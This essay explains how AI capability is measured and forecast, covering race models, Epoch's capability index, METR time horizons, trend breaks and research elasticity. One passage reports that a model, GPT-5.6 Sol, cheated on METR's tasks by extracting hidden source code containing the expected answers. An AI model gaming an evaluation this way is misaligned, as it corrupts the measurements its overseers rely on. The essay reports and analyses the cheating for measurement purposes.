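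Gan's results about the race itself are also general in this sense. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all. Slowing down gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. Gan asks how large a reduction in risk a lab would demand before it accepted one more month of delay:

racing lab's requirement = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

requirement under a common rule = r

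N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. The prize makes up a share π of what the industry stands to gain, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning it. A lab that races counts only its own share of the danger it creates, which turns r into N × r, and the second term is the pull of the prize. A common rule that slows every lab equally gives nobody a head start, so that term disappears. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, a racing lab demands a cut in risk of about 8.3% for each month, against 0.25% under the common rule. (The percentages refer to the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the whole period.)

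Neither formula contains φ, so the gap between the two requirements exists for any continuous, positive productivity function. Gan also shows that adding a lab raises the requirement if the industry's total danger stays the same. The requirement would fall to r if all labs immediately published everything they learned about capability. These results don't depend on whether F rises steadily or mostly in the final months.

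To conclude that racing labs move faster, Gan also has to assume that each month of delay prevents more risk when labs are doing more research. This is true in the baseline, but not for every calibration. If the full-speed period lasts only nine months, the benefit of an extra month of delay peaks when labs use 16% of their compute for research and declines beyond that. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs settle on the 50% research share that the calibration assumes.

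The dates are much less reliable. In the baseline, racing labs take 18 months to cover the range and labs under a common rule take 69. The 18 months is an assumption, because Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half their compute into research and scaled φ so that they would cover the range in that time. In what Gan describes as a slow case, racing labs take 36 months and labs under the common rule take 84. The rule still slows labs down, but the ratio between the two periods falls from 3.8 to 2.3. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's own forecasts for this range have medians of 9 to 18 months, but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

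## What does one unit of capability measure?

In the race models, the modeller chose what a unit of capability meant, but a forecaster needs an index that someone has measured on real systems. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, publishes the time horizon, which expresses an AI's ability as the length of task it can complete. A forecaster can also track effective compute, which measures what goes into a system. One unit means something different on each scale, and progress that looks steady on one can look explosive on another.

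### Joining test scores into one scale

Developers test AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. A single benchmark is a poor measure of capability because it distinguishes between systems only within a narrow range of capability. GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On an easy test, strong systems all score close to 100%.

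Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI, which places systems and benchmarks on the same scale. Each system has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D. The expected score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the system should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. If each answer is marked right or wrong, the score is also the system's chance of answering a randomly chosen question correctly.

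A computer estimates C, D and α by finding the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. This is possible because many systems have been tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose, for simplicity, that every slope is 1. The logistic curve then predicts a score of 50% for a system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, 88% for one 2 units above it and 12% for one 2 units below it. An old system scores 50% on an easy benchmark. A newer one scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one, so the hard benchmark must be 4 units above the easy one. The newest system is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 50%, which puts it 4 units ahead of the oldest, although they have no test in common.

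Ho and colleagues did this with 179 systems, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. They left out systems with results on three or fewer benchmarks because these would have overlapped too little with the rest. The ECI has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

The scores determine the relative sizes of the gaps between systems, but not the zero or the unit of the scale. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 100 to every C and every D, or if you double every C and D and halve every slope. Someone therefore has to choose the zero and the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, this doesn't mean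 that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Epoch AI also refits the whole model when new results arrive, so a system's value can move slightly even if nobody has retested it.

A few ECI points can still make a large difference to a model's score on a particular test. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 nano has an ECI of about 139 and solves 8% of the FrontierMath problems, while GPT-5 mini, on its medium setting, has an ECI of about 142 and solves 19%. On an easy benchmark, the same ECI gap might make almost no difference, since both models would already score near 100%.

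### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

The time horizon replaces the abstract difficulty D with a concrete measure, the time a skilled person needs for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a person takes, regardless of how long the AI takes.

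The current version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR sets the human times. Typically, about four engineers attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times for the successful attempts. If two people succeed, one in 30 minutes and the other in two hours, the task length is one hour. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get valid measurements this way and used an expert's value instead.

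Each AI then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

In this formula, p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes, and a and b are two numbers that METR estimates for each AI. At p = 1/2 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the t for which log2(t) = a ÷ b. If a is 4.2 and b is 0.6, the horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes. The same AI has a 65% chance of success on tasks half as long, and an 80% chance on tasks that take 26 minutes.

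This is the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. This gives the unit a plain meaning, but it is easy to misread. METR (2026) warns that the time horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own. An AI with a two-hour horizon might spend ten minutes or all day on a task that takes a person two hours. An employer also cannot safely rely on it for such tasks, because half of the attempts fail.

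### Measuring what goes into a system

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a lab doubles its training compute and finds methods that need a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold.

Chips and running times give the first factor, but researchers have to infer the second from what the resulting systems can do. Ho and colleagues use the equation

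C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability that comes with a given multiplication of compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms (a different b from METR's slope). Effective compute is then F × e^(b/k), and capability is k times its logarithm. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared systems of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same methods and data. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average k of 0.168, so ten times the effective compute adds about 0.39 to C on their original scale. The separate families gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, which means anything from 0.28 to 0.46 for the same tenfold increase.

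Effective compute also works as a single number only if an algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs. If a new method saves proportionally more compute in large runs, k changes as well as b, and no single multiplier describes the gain. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this. Forecasters who use effective compute to predict the ECI are also using a quantity that was partly derived from the capability scores.

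### How the scale changes the picture

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an AI has a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. This would happen if tasks were long chains of small steps and failing at any step ruined the whole task. The AI's success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would be its half-life.

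Let the failure rate be e^(−q) per minute, where q rises as the AI becomes more reliable. The chance of getting through a task of t minutes is

p = exp(−t × e^(−q))

Setting p to one half and taking logarithms gives t × e^(−q) = ln 2, and therefore

50% horizon = ln 2 × e^q

Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. When q rises by 1 in each time step, an observer could see any of the following:

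| q | Failure rate per minute | 50% horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.83% | 38 minutes | 33% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 1.7 hours | 67% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 4.7 hours | 86% |
| 7 | 0.09% | 12.7 hours | 95% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 34.4 hours | 98% |

Progress on the q scale is perfectly steady, but the horizon in hours grows exponentially, and each step adds more hours than all the earlier steps combined. The success rate on one-hour tasks rises by 33 percentage points in the first step and only 3 in the last, so someone who followed only that benchmark would think progress had nearly stopped.

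In the invented model of the first section, C could stand for 10 × q. Each year would then add 10 points to C and 1 to q, and the milestone of 100 would mean a horizon of about 254 hours, a little over six working weeks. In year 5, C is 50, halfway to the milestone, but the horizon is 1.7 hours, less than 1% of its final length. A modeller who instead let C rise by equal numbers of hours would get a horizon of about 127 hours in year 5, although both models start in nearly the same place and reach the milestone in year 10.

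The milestone must also specify a success rate. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, the tasks an AI completes 99% of the time are about one seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. Requiring 99% success on the same 254-hour tasks would mean raising q by another 4.2, which is 42 more points on C and would take more than four extra years.

The ECI leaves similar freedom. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The test scores can't establish this by themselves. If someone replaced every C with e^C and every D with e^D, and changed the formula to

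score = C^α ÷ (C^α + D^α)

it would predict exactly the same scores. Equal steps on the old scale would become equal multiples on the new one. The ECI counts two gains as equal because the logistic formula treats them as equal. Ho and colleagues also tried a different formula, in which scores rise in a straight line until they hit 0% or 100%, and it fitted the data about as well.

The two indices do agree fairly closely on how they relate to each other. Ho and colleagues found that a system's C predicts the logarithm of its time horizon, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit:

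horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points on its published scale corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The ECI therefore behaves much like q. If it rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially.

Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal gains in capability either. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian allowed that amount to vary, and estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five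 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR-style curves did on all twelve measures.

Their method also gives each AI an ability score, calculated without using human task times. Curiously, once rescaled, these scores almost matched the horizons from the METR-style fit, and did so more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of AI ability even if the minutes and hours on its axis are somewhat wrong. That would reassure someone who wants to know how fast the index is rising more than someone whose milestone is a month-long task.

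### Do AI systems fail at a constant rate?

If the failure rate is constant, as Ord's theory assumes, a system's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5)). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system in his data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the measurements.

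METR first estimated the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a later system, at 27 minutes and its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes, so the theory clearly fails here. Claude Opus 4.5 failed more often at short tasks, and less often at long ones, than a constant failure rate would imply.

Ord has since changed his mind, after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concludes that failure rates fall as a task goes on, so an AI that has worked for an hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second hour.

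Zhao (2026) replies in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the success curve can't show this, because tasks also differ from one another. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an AI's failure rate is constant within each task, but its half-life is 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is 49 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 7, a ratio of 0.15. The early failures come mostly from the difficult tasks and the long successes from the easy ones, so this ratio can arise without the AI changing as it works.

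Repeated attempts at the same task can help to separate the two explanations. With a constant failure rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, even when the half-lives vary. If failure rates fell during a task, two successes at the short task would be less likely than one at the long task. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found that, for five frontier systems in the older version of the task suite, two successes were too common for a constant or falling rate. In the current version, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

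Zhao's test relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm, most importantly that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. Even if the result for the older suite is right, it could mean that failure rates rise during a task, or only that the time a task takes humans is a rough guide to its difficulty. The evidence rules out a single half-life for all tasks, but it doesn't yet show what should replace it.

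The link between q and the horizon can remain exponential even if the rate isn't constant. If a better AI cuts its failure rate on every task by the same factor, the 50% horizon is still proportional to e^q, with some other number in place of ln 2, and the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon stays fixed. But between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 4.9 and the 80% horizon by a factor of only 1.8. The first implies that q rose by 1.6, and the second implies a rise of 0.6.

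Some of this difference is probably noise. Nguyen and Fithian confirm an earlier METR finding that results are easier to predict when every AI has the same slope, b, which also gives them all the same ratio. Until there are long enough records to tell, a forecaster who uses the time horizon as C has to state which success rate it refers to, because the size of the increment may depend on that rate.

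### Where the tasks run out

A time horizon is most reliable when an AI solves many tasks somewhat shorter than its horizon and fails many somewhat longer ones. Few tasks remain that the best systems might fail. METR's current suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, the longest taking about 30 hours, and METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 (METR, 2026). In its progress report for February, METR (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

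Above that point, the horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose an AI succeeds at 70% of 16-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 43 hours if the slope b is 0.6, and 69 hours if the slope is 0.4. If it succeeds at 80%, the horizons are 79 and 177 hours. With only a dozen tasks of that length, one or two results could change the success rate from 70% to 80%.

Small decisions in the analysis also matter more here. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting method, the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%, while those of older systems changed less.

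The clearest case so far is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Its estimate of the horizon depends on how it scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
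|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Leaving the cheating out isn't neutral, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The first and last differ by more than four and a half doublings. By the rule of thumb Epoch AI gave when it launched the ECI, that would be about 23 ECI points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

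METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. Because that judgement relied partly on the trend, a forecaster can't use it as fresh evidence that the trend has continued.

The ECI has no fixed ceiling, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as systems approach the maximum score on old ones. Its upper end is still uncertain, because few systems do well on a new benchmark, and low scores make it difficult to tell whether the test is hard or extremely hard. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method makes the newest benchmarks look somewhat harder than they are.

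## Does capability rise by equal amounts in equal times?

AI might plausibly advance at a steady rate on both the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon, and both have records several years long. On the ECI, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, an average rise of about 12 points a year.

The average hides an uneven start. The table gives the best score of any released model in the middle of each month, using data from Epoch AI with Astra's score added. (GPT-4 has 126.2 here because these data come from a later refit of the index.)

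| Date | Best score so far | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| September 2023 | 126.2 | 0 |
| March 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| September 2024 | 136.6 | 10.1 |
| March 2025 | 142.7 | 6.1 |
| September 2025 | 150.0 | 7.3 |
| March 2026 | 158.6 | 8.6 |
| September 2026 | 167 | 8.4 |

The frontier barely moved for a year after GPT-4. Since September 2024 it has gained between 6 and 9 points every half year, which is close to the equal steps the update rule assumes.

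The gain of 10.1 points depends heavily on one release date. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If they had come out a week later, that half year would show a gain of 3.5 points and the next one 12.7. The frontier moves only when someone releases a better model, so it rises in steps even if the research behind it advances smoothly. For example, Claude Fable 5's record of 9 June 2026 stood until September, when Astra scored 4.5 points more.

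### How Epoch AI found a break in 2024

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the frontier grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The analysis covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, but only the 17 that set a new record on release count towards the trend. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a corner. It tried 5,000 dates for the corner and for each found the slopes that best fit the 17 scores. The best date was 8 April 2024, and the frontier rose 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

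A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more adjustable parameters. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which penalise extra parameters. The Akaike criterion favours the bent line by a factor of 13.5, and the Bayesian criterion by 5.7. This is decent evidence for a break, though it comes from few data points.

The date and size of the break are much less certain. Epoch AI drew new samples from its data at random, with repeats allowed, and refitted the lines each time. In the middle 90% of results, the break fell between March 2023 and August 2024, and the later slope was 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one.

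Even the end of that range comes before the first reasoning models, which are the usual explanation for the faster progress. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same puzzle about the time horizon, which seems to grow faster from February or March 2024.

The fitted line may steepen early partly because its two segments have to meet. If the frontier jumped in September 2024 and then rose faster, a line that can't jump would have to steepen before then to reach the new level. Epoch AI's more recent analysis fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, with slopes of 14 and 6 points a year respectively. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is already 4.7 points above the other. Extended backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line in February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out. This explanation remains uncertain, because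 the LessWrong post also points to several models without built-in reasoning that lie on the faster trend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump and tested curves that keep getting steeper. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, checked how well they predicted the following months, then added the next result and repeated this. A pair of separate lines predicted best overall on the ECI, on the logarithm of METR's time horizon and on an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others.

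A single straight line best fitted a fourth measure, which is built from a coding test called WeirdML V2. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup developers have not recently trained for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend could easily go undetected.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Their agreement may also be weaker evidence than it looks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a flaw shared by the ECI and the time horizon could explain the acceleration in both.

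Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines, which is awkward for a forecaster. Ho and colleagues likewise warn that their method looks for a single breakpoint, while a real acceleration might be more continuous. Progress was fairly clearly faster after 2024 than before, but the data don't show whether it then settled at a new steady rate. The half-yearly gains in the table rise gradually from 6 to above 8.

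### Doubling times depend on where the record starts

When capability is measured by time horizon, a steady increment means a constant doubling time. METR found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 89 days using only data since 2024. Globaia, which charts AI trends on its website, gives 129 days for the period since 2023. The last column below shows how long the horizon would take at each rate to grow from one hour to a working month of 167 hours.

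| Data used | Doubling time | Doublings a year | One hour to one working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 1.8 | 4.2 years |
| From 2023 | 129 days | 2.8 | 2.6 years |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 1.8 years |

All three rates come from largely the same chart. The rate fitted to the most recent data is the most relevant to the present, but it is based on fewer models, so a couple of unusually strong or weak ones can change it a lot. Epoch AI fitted its bent line to METR's results and found a speed-up of only 40%, starting in October 2024.

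The horizon isn't much use for late 2026 either, because the leading systems' horizons are now so long that METR no longer trusts its tasks to measure them. The ECI is the better measure for that period.

### A forecast from April 2024

Suppose someone in April 2024 wanted to predict the ECI frontier in September 2026, 2.4 years ahead. The best model was GPT-4 Turbo, at 127.6. At the earlier rate of about 8 points a year, the forecast is

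127.6 + 8 × 2.4 ≈ 147

At 15 points a year, the projected score is about 164. Astra scored 167, so the new rate misses by 3 points and the old rate by 20.

The error looks worse when measured in time. At 8 points a year, the frontier would have reached 167 in early 2029, two and a half years late, while at 15 points a year it would have reached it in November 2026, less than three months late. Uncertainty about the old rate doesn't account for the first forecast's error. Epoch AI's range for the slope before the break is 6 to 11 points a year, and even 11 gives only 154 by the date the frontier actually reached 167.

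However, nobody could have used the better rate at the time, because Epoch AI estimated it from results up to December 2025. Most of the agreement between 164 and 167 therefore comes from comparing a line with the points it was fitted to. A fairer test starts from December 2025, when the best model was GPT-5.2 Pro, at 155.1. Nearly nine months at 15.5 points a year would bring the frontier to about 166.

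Epoch AI's more recent trend, based on records up to June 2026, passed a similar test. For 3 September it gives 165.3, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8 for the next record, and Astra's score fell well inside that range. But the range is almost 9 points wide, or more than seven months of progress at the current rate, so the score could also have fallen inside it if progress had been speeding up moderately.

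### Why errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond's random walk with drift is the statistical version of the fixed increment:

C(next) = C(now) + drift + shock

The shock is random noise that averages zero, so the forecaster adds the drift once for each step ahead. The forecast can be wrong because shocks accumulate and because the forecaster has to estimate the drift from a limited record.

Let σ be the typical size of a shock (its standard deviation), h the number of steps ahead and n the number of past steps used to estimate the drift. If shocks are independent, the accumulated shocks have a variance of σ² × h. The estimated drift is an average over n steps, so its variance is σ² ÷ n. The forecast repeats that error h times, which multiplies its variance by h². Adding the two and taking the square root gives

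typical forecast error = σ × √(h + h² ÷ n)

In the coin-flip version of the invented model, σ is 5. Someone who has watched the index for five years and forecasts the next five has a typical error of 15.8 points, against 11.2 if they knew the drift exactly. For a forecast ten years ahead, the typical error is 27.4 points, against 15.8 with the drift known. When a forecast covers more years than the record, uncertainty about the drift contributes more to the error than future luck does, and the error grows almost in proportion to the number of years ahead.

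Farmer and Lafond tested this at many points in their 53 records by estimating the drift from a short stretch of earlier data, forecasting the later data and comparing the forecasts with what happened. The errors grew the further ahead they forecast, much as the theory predicts, but were larger than independent shocks would produce. The theory fit the results reasonably well when they allowed each shock to be correlated with the one before. After they scaled the errors by each technology's volatility, the errors for all the technologies followed roughly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore use the records of many technologies to judge how far to trust a forecast about one of them.

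The formula's forecast from half-yearly gains in the ECI depends heavily on how the forecaster treats 2024. The last four gains average 7.6 points, with a σ of about 1.2. They give a forecast of 197 for the frontier two years after September 2026, with a typical error of about 3. All seven gains average 5.8 points, with a σ of about 4.1, and give a forecast of 190 for the same date, with a typical error of 10.

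Neither σ is reliable with so few points. The narrower forecast also assumes that the drift will not change again. The formula allows for error in measuring the drift but not for changes in the drift, and such a change made the forecast from April 2024 wrong.

### How published forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and later graded its predictions for that year. It found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months, and an event due at the end of 2027 moves to around mid-2029. The project later revised the 65% upwards.

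AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, from August 2026, moved the dates slightly earlier. In a further update that November, after METR had reported on the pace of progress at Anthropic, all six authors expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

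According to Globaia, that update puts AI's speed-up of AI research about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. The earlier grade covered a different year and mostly different quantities, so the two don't conflict. The update also shows how far a forecast can move on new evidence, since three months earlier even the most bullish author had given a pace this fast less than a 4% chance.

Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts, underestimated the pace of progress. Their median forecast for the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes in May. The gap is about an eighth of a doubling, which would take four weeks even at the slow rate of one doubling every 207 days.

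The forecasters hadn't assumed slow progress. Getting to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 from the 27 minutes that METR first gave Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, takes almost three doublings, or one about every four months. That was in line with the trend since 2023, but the horizon grew faster. (METR has changed its task suite since that first estimate, so some of the difference may come from the measurement.)

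*AI 2027* overestimated progress for 2025 and the surveyed experts underestimated it for 2026, so the record doesn't support a simple rule such as doubling every expert's estimate. One scenario and one survey question are also too little evidence to tell which kind of forecaster is more accurate.

### Did the trend break again in late 2025?

METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and concluded, in a report published on 5 November 2026, that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. On that index, the company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, a ratio of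 1.9 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Public models alone don't show that progress is accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that they fit a single jump in capability, at the model called Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after. He argues that the unreleased models METR saw rule this out. Writers at Scheme, whom Globaia cites, are less sure. They think one bigger training run could have caused the jump, in which case the lasting speed-up might be only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

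One company's progress can also differ from the frontier's. Adding other companies' models to METR's analysis lowers the speed-up to 1.4 times. METR thinks this figure would be more accurate if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, but too low if its rivals' older models were better adapted to the benchmarks.

Epoch AI's scores suggest that Anthropic was catching up. Anthropic's best model was 3 points behind the leader at the end of September 2025, and by June 2026 it held the record. Over those eight months, Anthropic's best score rose by 15.6 points, or about 22 a year, and the frontier rose by 12.5, or about 18 a year. The frontier's rate was somewhat above its long-run rate of 14 or 15 points a year, but not double it.

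METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't do much to settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

A newer public result from Globaia also points upwards, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. This figure comes from a later estimate of the whole index, which puts GPT-4 at 122, so it shouldn't be plotted on the same line as Epoch AI's September data. But every version fixes GPT-5 at 150, so the frontier has gained 24 points in the 15 months since GPT-5 came out, or about 19 points a year. This rate depends on a single model, and Globaia leaves open whether the jump is a one-off.

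One of the two remaining readings of the whole record is that progress changed pace once, when reasoning models arrived, and has been steady since. Results from the leading public models up to September 2026 support this reading well, and Astra was close to the level projected from the trend line.

On the other reading, the trend breaks every so often and people find out late. Epoch AI's analysis of the April 2024 break used data from up to 20 months afterwards. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR published its evidence of an October 2025 change a year after it happened, and judged that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration.

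A change in the rate of progress can't be detected immediately. Trends of 8 and 15 points a year are only 3.5 points apart after six months, and Epoch AI's 90% range for a single record-setting model typically extends about 3 points either way, so a clear difference takes about a year to appear. The steady stretch since late 2024 is only two years long, so another break could have started in its final year and the stretch would still look much like a straight line.

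Suppose the increment in the invented model doubles from 10 to 20 in year 5, when C is 50 and the forecast still puts the milestone five years away. A forecaster who needs 20 months to confirm the change will do so when C has reached 83, ten months before the milestone.

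## How much progress does extra investment buy?

In the invented model, raising the investment modifier m from 1 to 2 brings the milestone forward from year 10 to year 5. The model leaves open how much money that takes. A simple way to fill the gap is

m = (budget ÷ usual budget)^λ

The exponent λ is the research elasticity, the percentage rise in research output from a 1% rise in research input. At λ = 1, doubling the budget doubles m. At λ = 1/2, the value in Gan's race model, doubling the budget raises m only to about 1.41. The index then gains 14.1 points a year and reaches the milestone in year 7.1.

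| Research elasticity | Milestone with double the budget | Budget needed to get there in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | year 5 | 2 times the usual |
| 0.5 | year 7.1 | 4 times |
| 0.14 | year 9.1 | 141 times |

The lowest value is the default for research spending in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how investment in AI affects the economy. Epoch AI calculated it by multiplying two rough estimates. Records of the chess program Stockfish suggest that 1% more research labour speeds up progress by about 0.4%, and 1% more money buys about 0.35% more labour. Epoch AI treats anything up to 1 as possible, so the table covers most of the range a forecaster would have to consider.

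### Duplicated work and harder ideas

Growth economists use a fuller formula, the research production function:

growth in ideas = constant × (research input)^λ × (existing ideas)^φ

The stock of ideas is usually measured by what it achieves, such as the number of transistors on a chip. An elasticity λ below 1 can mean that researchers duplicate each other's work, or that a lab hires the best people first. The exponent φ, which is unrelated to the function φ in Gan's equation, describes how past discoveries affect new ones. At φ = 1, a constant number of researchers makes ideas grow by a constant percentage. Below 1, that growth rate falls as ideas accumulate, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find. If φ is between 0 and 1, old discoveries still help researchers make new ones, but not enough to keep the growth rate constant.

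Suppose C in the invented model gains 10 points each time the stock of ideas doubles, with λ at 1 and φ at 0.8. To keep C rising by 10 points a year, research input has to grow by about 15% a year. If research input stays constant, C gains 9.4 points in the first year and takes 21.6 years to reach the milestone, by which time it is rising by 2.5 points a year. Although φ affects how long each stage takes, doubling research input from the start would still halve the total wait, because the proportion by which extra research shortens the wait depends only on λ.

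*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known measurements of this effect. It defines research productivity as the rate of progress in a field divided by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a chip has grown at a steady 35% or so a year, a trend known as Moore's law. Maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by the same factor.

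In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated the number of researchers from research spending. They added up the spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers from 1971 to 2014, and divided it by the average income of college graduates. This gives the number of skilled workers the money could have hired. The result depends on which spending they include, because conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung also do research that has little to do with processors. Their industry-wide measures give factors from 8 to 26.

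Research productivity in chips fell by about 7% a year while transistor counts grew by 35%. With λ set to 1, 1 − φ is 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2, so φ is 0.8, the value in the example above. For the US economy as a whole, 1 − φ is 3.4, so diminishing returns have been much milder in chips. Research productivity in chips fell so quickly because research effort grew so quickly. Setting λ to 3/4 would reduce the yearly fall in chip research productivity from 6.8% to 5.1%.

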